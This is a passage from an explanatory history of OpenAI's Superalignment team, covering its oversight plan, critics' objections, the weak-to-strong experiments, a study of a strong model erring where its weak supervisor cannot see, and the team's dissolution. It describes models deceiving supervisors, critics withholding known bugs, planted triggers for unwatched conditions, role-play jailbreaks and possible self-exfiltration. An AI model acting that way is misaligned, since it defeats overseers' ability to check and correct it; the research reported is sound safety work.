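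He saw a similar problem with facts. RLHF rewards the model for repeating a labeller's false beliefs, and it may train the model to leave out correct biology that the labeller doesn't know.

Judging work is often easier than doing it, as Leike emphasised, so RLHF may still work after a model becomes better than people at a task. A model may also apply what it learned on easy tasks to hard ones. InstructGPT followed instructions in German although its training data was almost entirely in English. But ChatGPT's refusals to help with crimes could disappear when a user asked it to play a role, and Leike didn't think anyone knew why the first behaviour had generalised and the second hadn't. Good scores from human raters are therefore no reason to trust a model on work the raters cannot judge. This conclusion is slightly weaker than the announcement's claim that current techniques "will not scale",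 but it is enough to justify looking for new ones.

### An automated alignment researcher

The team planned to align an AI system of roughly human ability, then have many copies of it do the research on how to align more capable systems. This idea was already part of OpenAI's approach before the team existed, as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) noted, but the name, the deadline and the compute were new.

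Leike imagined AI taking over kinds of task rather than replacing employees one by one. Some of these tasks are ordinary machine learning, such as running an experiment and reading the results. Others are specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiment would be most useful for judging whether to trust a model. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work and takes no time over it, the same number of people can produce 1/(1 − *f*) times as much research. Automating 90% of the work therefore gives ten times as much research, and automating 99.9% gives a thousand times as much. This is why Leike cared so much about the last few percent. The formula is optimistic, though, because someone also has to check the AI's work.

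The team had tried to get help from GPT-4 and found it not very useful. Leike expected others to build more capable models whatever his team did, and said the team's job was to make such a model trustworthy enough to use. He wanted a good idea of the necessary techniques within two years and a mostly finished automated researcher within three. That would leave about a year to work on aligning superintelligence.

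An untrustworthy AI doing alignment research could recommend a method that secretly gives it, or a later system, more power. To guard against this, Leike wanted to train the model with some techniques and check it afterwards with others. He wanted to keep the two sets separate because a model trained on the checks could learn to pass them without being trustworthy.

**Scalable oversight** means using AI to help people judge work that they cannot reliably judge alone. The simplest version is a second model that criticises the first one's work. A programmer who missed a bug can often confirm it once someone points it out. Leike told Wiblin about a randomised experiment in which people found 50% more problems in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms.

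The critic might also leave out flaws it can detect. To measure this, Leike proposed training one copy of a model to tell good code from code with a deliberately planted bug, and asking another copy to describe any bugs it finds. If the first copy recognises 80 out of 100 bad programs but the second explains what is wrong with only 50, the model has information about roughly 30 bugs that it doesn't report. Leike called this difference the "discriminator-critique gap". A small gap would be somewhat reassuring, because a model that could plant a bug could presumably also recognise it.

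Filan wondered whether this just moved the problem, since people might accidentally train a critic whose criticisms only sound good, then rely on it to train another critic with the same fault. Leike agreed that this was a serious worry, and said that whether it would happen was one of the main things the team had to find out. He hoped to measure it by training a deceptive model and seeing whether the critics caught the deception.

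**Generalization** concerns how a model behaves on work that nobody checks. The team was studying it by dividing sets of questions into easy ones, which a small model answers correctly, and hard ones. The researchers could then train a large model on only the easy questions and test it on the hard ones. If they understood what made this work, they could train a model on questions whose answers people are sure of and have more confidence in its answers to other questions.

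**Automated interpretability** means using AI to work out what is happening inside a model. OpenAI had already asked GPT-4 to explain each of about 300,000 neurons, the small computing units in a neural network, in the older GPT-2. GPT-4 looked at which words activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. One neuron, for example, responded to things connected with Canada. The researchers scored each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict when the neuron would be active on new text. Most of the explanations were poor, partly because a single neuron often does several unrelated jobs. Leike thought that alignment might be possible without interpretability, and that even perfect interpretability wouldn't be enough. But he thought it would be crazy not to look, since researchers can measure every part of an artificial network exactly.

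The last part of the plan was to test the whole process on **deliberately misaligned models**. Leike compared this to hiring someone to break into your office and shake your hand. The team might train a model to run a particular harmless command whenever its input suggests nobody is watching, then see whether the other methods detect this behavior. He did not want to train a model to copy itself out of OpenAI's computers, in case it succeeded.

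Commercial pressure mattered less for this plan than for a chatbot. Customers may leave if safety training makes a product less capable, but an automated researcher only has to be useful to OpenAI. Leike was happy for it to be slow and inefficient if that made it easier to trust.

### Mowshowitz's objections

Zvi Mowshowitz went through the announcement almost line by line in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*. He praised the commitment and gave the description of the problem an A+, but responded "Oh no" to the plan to build an automated alignment researcher.

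He objected that alignment research requires such broad abilities that a system able to do it would already be an AGI, which OpenAI would have to align before getting any help from it. The system would also have to fall within a narrow range of ability, because one below human level would be useless and one above it might be too dangerous. OpenAI had conceded in its 2022 plan, part of which the blogger dmm reposted, that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous if they were not properly aligned.

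Leike replied in the comments that his team was not trying to build such a system, only preparing to align one. He also thought the target was wider than Mowshowitz feared, because language models had been moving fairly slowly through the range of human ability, and GPT-4 was about as good overall as a well-read undergraduate. He expected a period in which models would be very useful for alignment research, as long as they were sufficiently aligned. The improvements that make a model useful for alignment research also make it useful for building more powerful AI. Leike had argued to Filan that alignment would gain more from automation because its research community was much smaller, but that holds only if companies use their automated researchers for alignment.

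Mowshowitz also asked how a less intelligent system could ever align a more intelligent one. Leike told Wiblin that he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that perhaps nobody alive could. His answer, the most important idea in the plan, was that people only have to align the next model, which he called GPT-N+1, well enough for it to help with the one after that. He argued that an AI as smart as the smartest people could solve any problem they can.

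This sounded to Mowshowitz like the game of telephone, in which a message gets more garbled each time it is passed on. As an invented example, if each of ten independent steps had a 95% chance of working, the chance that all ten worked would be only about 60%. Leike replied that the model at each step doesn't have to pass on its own values. It might suggest a better training method, which people could check and then use to train a new model from scratch. He compared this to writing the first compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Programmers wrote a very simple one by hand and used it to build better ones.

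The reply works as long as people can understand and check the suggested method. Later methods may be too complicated for that, and then people have to rely on the judgement of earlier models after all. Leike expected people to have good tools for checking by then, so much depends on whether evaluating research is easier than producing it.

Leike thought evaluating work was easier than producing it. You can choose a good smartphone without being able to build one, and reviewing a scientific paper takes much less time than writing it. Mowshowitz answered that evaluation is easy in most cases but hard in exactly the ones that matter. Judging a chess position, for example, takes nearly the same skill as playing well. Leike agreed, but pointed out that anyone can tell who has won. That helps less with alignment, because if a deceptive system behaves exactly like an aligned one until it is strong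 enough to act, nobody can tell which it is until it is too late.

They also disagreed about testing. Mowshowitz warned that if researchers keep rejecting models in which they find signs of deception, they will end up with a model whose deception they can't find. Leike said the risk depended on how often they tested. If the interpretability researchers examine only one model a week and report only whether it passed, the training process gets at most one bit of information a week about how to avoid detection.

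Leike had also said that how well GPT-5 was aligned would show whether the team was making progress. Mowshowitz called it "fatal" to measure superalignment that way, because a method could work on GPT-5 and fail on something smarter. Leike accepted that success with GPT-5 would not mean that the problem of aligning superintelligence was solved. But he argued that a method for aligning human-level AI researchers has to work on some weaker model first, and he wanted evidence from real systems.

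Mowshowitz argued more convincingly about what could go wrong, and Leike about what to do next. Leike's answers don't show that the process would reach superintelligence safely. But every other plan also needs someone to solve the problem, and his had the advantage of starting with experiments people could run in 2023.

### Other first reactions

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told Reuters that the first human-level AI could run amok before anyone got it to solve alignment. Leike answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that aligning a human-level system well enough for research is much easier than solving the problem once and for all. Leahy called this a sensible point and asked how OpenAI would make sure that the system did not exceed human level.

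Oliver Habryka didn't think that spending money on alignment proved much, because companies already needed to steer their models better to sell them. He offered to bet that the team's work would be immediately profitable. Leike said that some of it would be, such as scalable oversight, but that most of it probably wouldn't. Habryka's argument resembled Jessica Dai's complaint later that year about "product development in disguise", although he was worried about superintelligence and she thought talk of it was itself dangerous.

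Yann LeCun, a prominent machine learning researcher who was sceptical of extinction risk, objected to the word "solve". He wrote that engineers made jet engines safe through continual refinement, and that nobody ever "solved" them. Ajeya Cotra, who worried about catastrophic risk, agreed that there was no single problem to solve once and for all. She added that even a system trying its best to do what its designers intended could cause a catastrophe if they, or someone who stole it, told it to do something terrible. But she was glad that people were planning ahead, because the technology might move too fast for them to deal with problems step by step.

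Christiano agreed with many of Leike's claims about the approach, but complained that Leike's list of reasons for optimism included successes he had expected anyway and left out the matching failures. He also thought debate and similar methods were unlikely to work indefinitely without major new ideas.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller demanded that OpenAI make a binding promise to abandon research on more capable AI if it had not solved alignment within four years. OpenAI made no such promise. Leike told Wiblin that if the team failed, it would have to admit it and argue that everyone should slow down, but that the decision would not be his.

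Users of Manifold, a website where people bet with play money, gave the team about a 15% chance of succeeding within four years. Leike told Filan that he was 85% confident that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. Unlike the Manifold estimate, his had no deadline. Mowshowitz bet against success on Manifold. He said this was partly because he trusted the team not to fool itself into announcing a solution it didn't have.

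### Why "superalignment"?

OpenAI seems to have introduced the word "superalignment" to AI. No earlier use in the field is well known, though an obscure one may exist. *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (2025) presents its formal definition of superalignment as the first, so OpenAI probably did not take the word from an established theory. Leike told Filan that "we" chose the name, but did not say who had suggested it.

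By Leike's account, OpenAI's alignment team had two halves in 2022. "Practical alignment" worked on the company's most capable current models, and "scalable alignment" worked on problems that did not exist yet. After ChatGPT became a huge product, practical alignment moved to other teams and grew to involve probably more than a hundred people, while scalable alignment became the core of the Superalignment team. Leike said the new name was meant to emphasise superintelligence, not to suggest that the other work didn't matter.

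Some people nevertheless took the announcement as a response to complaints about how companies used "alignment". Liron Shapira, who worried about extinction, wrote that what OpenAI had been calling "alignment" "wasn't what we needed to stay alive", but that superalignment sounded as if it was. Alex Lawsen didn't love the name but was glad that OpenAI had clearly separated this work from its current safety efforts. Nat McAleese, a member of the team, called it "the notkilleveryoneism team", borrowing the critics' joke. A pseudonymous commenter on a programmers' forum, hollerith, later claimed that OpenAI's writers had adopted "superalignment" to distinguish the original idea from newer meanings of "alignment".

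The timing fits this story, since the complaints on LessWrong had been going on for months, and McAleese's remark shows that at least one person on the team knew about them. But the remark only shows how McAleese described the team to that audience. Leike set a different goal, telling Filan that it was not enough for AI to avoid killing everyone and that he wanted a future in which people flourished.

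In the announcement, OpenAI called RLHF one of its "current techniques for aligning AI", which is the usage that critics disliked, and did not complain about the word "alignment". In his interviews, Leike continued to describe ChatGPT as aligned by RLHF, and said that RLHF had "put alignment on the map". He was therefore probably not trying to stop people from applying the word to chatbot training.

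The announcement also uses "Superalignment" only in its title and as the name of the team. Leike and Sutskever call the problem itself "superintelligence alignment". The simplest explanation is that the name is short for that phrase and meant a harder target. This agrees with what Leike said, and nothing in the announcement contradicts it.

The broader use of "alignment" probably still made the new name more useful. The prefix "super" would have added nothing in 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein defined "aligned" only for smarter-than-human systems. By 2023 OpenAI had more than a hundred people doing what it called alignment on existing products, so a small team working on future systems needed another name, whatever its members thought of the old one. Having a separate word for superintelligence also made it easier to go on using "alignment" for chatbots, a disadvantage for anyone who wanted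 the old meaning back.

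## The Superalignment team's research and its end, 2023 to 2024

Mowshowitz had asked how a less intelligent system could ever align a more intelligent one. In December 2023, five months after OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, the team published a paper describing an experiment on a small-scale version of that question. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), introduced it as the team's first. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team.

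### Small models in place of people

No superhuman AI existed in 2023, so nobody could test whether people could supervise one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small language model in place of the human supervisors and a large one in place of the superhuman AI. To illustrate the real problem, the paper gave the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No person could reliably judge whether the code did what the user had asked or was safe to run.

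They had a reason to hope that poor supervision might be enough. A model that can write such code probably also has some grasp of whether the code follows the user's instructions. The supervisor would then only have to get the model to use what it already knows. But training on a supervisor's answers also rewards the model for copying the supervisor's mistakes.

The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers trained a small model on half of a set of questions, using the correct answers. The small model then answered the other half and got some of them wrong. These answers were the "weak labels".
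2. They trained a large model on the weak labels, without any sign of which ones were wrong.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this score the ceiling.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in its original training as the smallest. None had been trained as an assistant, so they had learned only to predict text.

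To measure success, Burns and colleagues calculated how far the large model had climbed from the small model's score towards its own ceiling:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the questions right, the large model trained on its labels gets 75%, and the ceiling is 90%. The large model has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50%, of the gap. If it had also scored 60%, it would have recovered none of the gap.

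The measure resembles the Codex paper's test for misalignment, since the part of the gap that remains is work the large model could have done with better supervision. But the percentage means little when the gap is small. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 62%, a score of 61% counts as recovering half the gap. Calculating the percentage also requires the correct answers, which nobody would have for work that people cannot judge. Burns and colleagues allowed themselves to use the correct answers for research, but kept GPT-4 itself and about half of the language tests out of their experiments until they had settled on their methods.

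### Good at language tests, poor at preferences

| Task | What the model had to do | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Answer two-way questions, for example about ethics, common sense or the mood of a text | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest models | Rewarding the large model for confidence in its own answers |
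| Chess puzzles | Find the best next move | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Predict which of two answers people had preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the large model to predict the text of the conversations, which added 10 to 20 points |

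In nearly every combination of models, the large model did better than the small one that had supervised it. Burns and colleagues saw no obvious reason to expect this from a model trained on another model's mistakes.

The results were weakest on reward modelling, the task most relevant to alignment. A company training a superhuman assistant with RLHF would need its reward model to be better than its human raters. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly without further work. They did not know why reward modelling had gone so much worse than the language tests, and listed this as a question for future research.

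On chess puzzles, the problem was instead that larger models recovered a smaller share of the gap, and some that had learned from much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. The measure cannot show this decline because it compares the large model with its supervisor and its ceiling, but not with its own performance before puzzle training.

For chess, Burns and colleagues improved the results by testing Leike's idea that each model could help to align the next. The small model supervised a medium one, which supervised a larger one, which supervised the largest. Accuracy then kept rising as the final model grew, whereas it levelled off when the small model supervised the final one directly. Mowshowitz had expected such a chain to add errors at each step, as in the game of telephone, but in chess the extra steps improved the results. The same procedure helped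 only a little on the language tests and not at all on reward modelling. It was also a harder test than the chain Leike had in mind, because each model passed its own answers straight to the next instead of suggesting methods for people to check.

### Letting the large model disagree

The most successful method on the language tests made the large model less obedient. Ordinary training pulls its answer towards the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues added what they called an auxiliary confidence loss, which pulls its answer partly towards its own current opinion:

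loss = CE( f(x), (1 − α) · f_weak(x) + α · f_rounded(x) )

f(x) is the probability the large model gives to one of the two possible answers to question x, and f_weak(x) is the supervisor's probability for the same answer. f_rounded(x) is the large model's probability converted to 1 or 0, and CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. The weight α began at zero and rose over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the others, so training relied mainly on the supervisor at first and then gave more weight to the large model's own predictions.

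If the supervisor gives an answer a 0.30 probability of being right and the large model gives it 0.80, plain training would pull the large model's estimate down towards 0.30. With α at 0.75, the large model's 0.80 is rounded to 1 and the target becomes 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training no longer pulls that estimate down.

This method raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest model supervised the largest. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model usually performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The method sometimes made results worse when the two models were close in ability, and it did not work on ChatGPT's preference data.

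If the supervisor in the example had been 95% sure that the answer was wrong, the target would still have been about 0.76. The method works when the large model is usually right in a disagreement, as it was on these tests, because larger models are better at them. A supervisor who suspects that a system has the wrong goals can't assume that the system is usually right when they disagree.

### Where the analogy breaks

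Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment differed from the problem they cared about, and the difference they investigated most was imitation. A superhuman model trained on human writing would probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. If people then rewarded it for agreeing with them, it could learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the best answer it had. The large models in the experiment, however, were not very good at copying the small models that supervised them, and larger models repeated their supervisors' mistakes less often.

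To find out how much this mattered, the researchers made the supervisor trivial to copy by adding its answer to every question and then asking what the large model thought. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% without the confidence loss, and from around 80% to about 5% with it. This is the most worrying result in the paper, because the altered test is arguably closer to people supervising a system that understands them well.

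The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. In another test, Burns and colleagues compared two equally accurate sets of labels. The large model did much better than its labels when the errors were random, because they had no pattern for it to learn, but it gained very little when the errors followed a pattern it could reproduce exactly. People's errors often have a pattern, as in Leike's example of programmers who keep missing the same kinds of bug.

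Longer training can also make the strong model worse. In reward modelling, when the two models were far apart in size, the large one often improved at first and then declined before it had seen all the training data once. A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), later derived limits that fit this pattern. It traced the strong model's errors mainly to the quality of the weak model and the training objective, and warned against training too long on weak labels. The weak model also has to be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match how often it is right.

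Another difference is that the large models had been trained on a lot of human writing about similar tasks, probably including science questions like those in one of the tests. A superhuman model might have learned things that nobody has written down, and that knowledge could be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues tested this by using AlexNet, an old image-recognition network, to supervise newer networks trained on unlabelled pictures. The newer networks still recovered roughly half the gap. That is encouraging, although people are good at recognising objects.

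They also tried the approach Leike had described to Filan, which was to train a model on easy questions and test it on hard ones. Training on easy chess puzzles improved the models' average scores over all puzzles, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as models without the extra training, or slightly worse.

An appendix lists the other assumptions the method needs to help align superintelligence. One is that a model fresh from its original training will be highly intelligent but will not have long-term goals, and so will not already be deceiving anyone. This sets aside Bostrom's treacherous turn. Burns and colleagues also assumed that somewhat superhuman models would exist for long enough to help finish the work, and that nobody would have to settle hard questions about human values first. They did not think these assumptions were necessarily true, and wanted researchers to test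 them. They called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

### Would a strong model misbehave where its supervisor cannot see?

A large model can score well overall and still fail on particular kinds of cases. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for a model that behaves well on cases its supervisor understands but badly on cases the supervisor does not. They used the same arrangement of small and large models to train for harmlessness. The small model judged which of two answers in an Anthropic dataset was less harmful, and the large model learned from those judgements.

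The researchers then gave the large model another aim that conflicted with harmlessness. In the blunt version, training pushed the model further towards the harmful answer whenever it already favoured it. In the more realistic version, the model also learned from 4,000 examples of helpful answers. Bai and colleagues had found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so some loss of harmlessness was to be expected.

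Yang and colleagues wanted to know where the loss fell. They counted a model as knowing a case if, after training on the correct labels, it gave the right answer with at least 75% confidence. Ideally the large model would give way first on cases that neither model knew. The worst place for it to give way is on cases that it knows and its supervisor does not, because the supervisor has no means of noticing. The researchers measured this with a "deception score":

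deception score = new errors on cases that only the large model knows / all new errors

An error is new if the large model got the case right when harmlessness was its only aim. For instance, if the conflicting aim caused 200 new errors and 60 of them were on cases that only the large model could get right, the score would be 0.3.

In the reward-modelling tests, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest version of GPT-2. The scores rose as the gap in ability between the two models grew. The pattern was the same in methods such as direct preference optimization, where the large model learns which answer its supervisor prefers but not how sure the supervisor is.

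"Deception" is a strong word for this. Yang and colleagues treated any score above zero as deception, but randomly scattered errors would also produce a positive score, equal to the proportion of all cases that only the large model knew. They checked this for one of the supervisors and found that the score grew faster than that proportion as the large model became more capable. They inferred that stronger models are more inclined to deceive. A simpler explanation is that a supervisor's labels are least reliable where its confidence is low, so a conflicting aim can most easily change the large model's answers there. This would not require the large model to work out what its supervisor doesn't know.

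One of their tests fits the duller explanation. They trained the large model only on labels that the supervisor got right with high confidence, and the scores did not improve. They took this to suggest that the large model had some deeper way of detecting its supervisor's limits. But this training gives the large model no supervision on the cases its supervisor doesn't know, so it is hardly surprising that the other aim prevailed there.

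On either account, a company that checked its model only on questions its staff understood would miss these errors. Putting a model of intermediate size between the supervisor and the stronger model reduced the scores, as it had improved chess in Burns and colleagues' experiments. Yang and colleagues thought much room for improvement remained. They also found a similar pattern when there was no conflicting aim, but conceded that the supervisor's wrong labels might explain it.

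### Ten million dollars in grants

OpenAI announced a grant programme along with the paper. According to its *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI provided $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living expenses and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

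The grants were for work on superhuman systems, including weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk previewing the paper, Burns (2023) had also mentioned more than $2 million in prizes, but OpenAI moved that money into the grants.

### The dispute over computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" for aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the Superalignment team never received anything near that amount.

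Kahn's report relies on about six unnamed people who knew the team's work. They told him that the team received its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely turned the team down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

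The sources stayed anonymous because they were afraid of losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had not known about this clause and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never enforced it.

Leike made part of the same complaint under his own name. In public posts after he resigned, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute". This is good evidence of a shortage, but he did not say what share of compute the team had received.

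Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began, though their accounts could both be true. One said it had existed from the start, and five said it became worse after November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news, then publicly expressed regret for his part in it when the staff rebelled. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. According to the sources, Sutskever never returned to work or took any further part in directing the team, which lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute.

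In *Letter to OpenAI*, which Senator Schatz's office published, US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its pledge and, if not, what share of its compute it was devoting to safety research. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that it would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, as NDTV (2024) reported. He added that the company had always meant the promise to cover safety work by all its teams, not just one.

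The original announcement partly supports him. OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and called the new team its "chief basic research bet", but it also expected many other teams to contribute. Kahn's sources could therefore be right about what the team received even if OpenAI kept its promise. However, "safety-related research" is much broader than superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI's announcement described work on misuse, bias and disinformation as separate from the team's problem. The promise is far easier to keep if stopping people from jailbreaking ChatGPT counts towards the 20%.

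The wording also left the timing open. OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months into the four years. If OpenAI had planned to allocate the compute evenly, the problem should have received about 4% of the July 2023 total by then (20% × 10/48 ≈ 4.2%). One of Kahn's sources raised the possibility that OpenAI meant to use most of it in the fourth year, in which case 1% or 2% a year would have been enough for the first three years.

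A later estimate falls in that range. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, which Mowshowitz discussed in *OpenAI #16*. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, titled *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, Farrow and Marantz found that the team had received 1–2% of compute. It is unclear from the summary whether this means 1–2% of everything OpenAI had at the time or of what it had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had tripled in between, 2% of the new total would be 6% of the old one. Either figure is far below 20%, but on the most generous reading of the pledge, a team with 1–2% was on schedule. If OpenAI did plan to spend most of the compute in the fourth year, it would have had to give it to somebody else, because the team lasted less than a year.

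It is therefore fairly certain that the team was short of compute. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how much compute its other teams used for aligning superintelligence, and neither Kahn's sources nor Kwon's letter gave that figure.

### Two resignations and a reorganisation

Sutskever and Leike both left in the week of 13 May 2024. Sutskever wrote publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). But Leike wrote on 17 May that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also told OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change the culture.

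The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company told reporters that it had begun integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research "weeks ago". In Kahn's account, after Leike resigned, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. If both accounts are accurate, the reorganisation began while Leike was still in charge, so his departure cannot have been its only cause.

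Altman responded that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The next day Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer reply that he and Altman had signed. They wrote that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, and that it needed rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would concentrate on testing the models it was developing rather than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. "Theoretical" poorly describes the weak-to-strong paper, which consists almost entirely of experiments. But the team had been set up to prepare for systems that did not exist yet, which is different from testing the next product.

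Axios noted that Google and Meta had also broken up or scattered their safety and responsibility teams. The companies argued that such work is more useful when it is spread throughout an organisation than when it is confined to one team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for safety and a say in decisions. The Superalignment team's experience fits poorly with the critics' argument, because the team had a separate identity, a co-founder in charge and a public promise of compute, and still could not get the chips it wanted. It also offers the companies little support, because once OpenAI had spread the work over many teams, outsiders had no single group whose budget they could ask about.

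### Who had left by August

The resignations continued over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until April, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. This is one former employee's estimate, and it covers everyone working on AGI safety at OpenAI, not just the Superalignment team. Goldman also named several of those who had left, including John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, and Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Burns, Kirchner and Wu had written the weak-to-strong paper with Leike, Sutskever and seven others, so at least five of its twelve authors had now left. A leading machine learning conference had published the paper in July, two months after OpenAI dissolved the team that wrote it.

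Kokotajlo thought the departures were uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up" while the company turned towards products, though he could not speak for everyone who left. He believed OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and was not ready for the consequences. He also claimed its communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks.

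An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record, believed in its scientific approach to risk and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. OpenAI had set up a committee in May to advise on safety and security, and in August Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, joined its board. Kokotajlo himself said that some researchers who stayed had moved to other teams, where OpenAI let them work on similar projects.

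## What happened to the word "superalignment" after May 2024

The word "superalignment" stayed in use after OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team. One of the team's leaders kept using it after moving to a rival company, a former colleague used it as a chapter title, and academic researchers wrote surveys of superalignment and proposed new definitions. OpenAI reorganised its safety staff several more times, giving the teams other names.

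### Leike, Aschenbrenner and Sutskever

Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after he publicly criticised OpenAI's priorities. He wrote that he was excited to "continue the superalignment mission" with a new team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research (Fortune, 2024). All three topics came from the OpenAI plan, but he did not mention two other parts of it, automated interpretability and tests on deliberately misaligned models.

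Leike later described his research as work on "the hard problem of alignment", which he explained as training AI systems to follow human intent on tasks that people find difficult to evaluate directly. This is close to the question he and Sutskever asked in 2023, but that question was about systems much smarter than people. A task can be hard to evaluate long before such systems exist, for instance when a model writes more code overnight than its user could read in a month. Leike also listed robustness to jailbreaks among his team's subjects, though in 2023 he had told Wiblin that getting very good at stopping jailbreaks would not help much with the hard problems of aligning superintelligence.

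Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*, he wrote that he was not a "doomer" and that misaligned superintelligence was "probably not the biggest AI risk". But after a year of working with Sutskever and the Superalignment team, he thought the technical problem was real because current techniques would not scale to superhuman systems.

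Aschenbrenner used "superalignment" for the same problem as OpenAI had, but he thought the problem was important even if extinction was not the main danger. He described alignment techniques as ways to "reliably control, steer, and trust" AI systems. "Control" was Bostrom's word, and on its own it would cover a hostile machine in a perfect box. But nobody would trust such a machine, so the three verbs together are closer to what MIRI meant by "aligned" in 2014.

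Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence that same month. The name kept the reference to superintelligence but replaced "alignment" with "safe", a word Soares had disliked because it could describe a harmless but useless machine. It also described what the company intended to build, whereas the Superalignment team had left building more capable models to others.

### What academic papers used it for

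Nine papers published between December 2024 and May 2026 show how broad the meaning of "superalignment" became. They are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common each meaning was.

Several papers keep OpenAI's meaning. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, credits OpenAI with the concept and explains it as keeping future superintelligent systems aligned with human values. It lists scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization as the two general approaches. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) uses the word for the problem of scalable oversight of superintelligence. It objects to plans like Leike's, in which each AI helps to align the next, because people would drop out of the process once the systems passed human ability, even though human values keep changing. It proposes training a reasoning model to split a hard task into pieces simple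 enough for an aligned AI of human ability to solve and judge. This keeps people involved, but a plan can be bad even if every piece of it looks fine, as when each clerk in an embezzlement scheme processes an ordinary invoice.

The survey *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2024; revised June 2026) describes superalignment as the process of "supervising, controlling, and governing artificial superintelligence". *What is superalignment?*, an explainer by Jonker and McGrath for IBM's website, defines it in the same words. The definition still concerns superintelligence, but it leaves out what the system is trying to do. Bostrom's perfect box would count as control, and a treaty might count as governing, although Krueger had given treaties as an example of something that reduces existential risk *without* being alignment.

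The survey also traces superalignment to research on scalable oversight. This matches OpenAI's history, where the half of the alignment team that worked on "scalable alignment" became the core of the Superalignment team. But scalable oversight supplied only the method, and the requirement that the system be smarter than people was already in MIRI's 2014 research programme.

### Learning from bad labels

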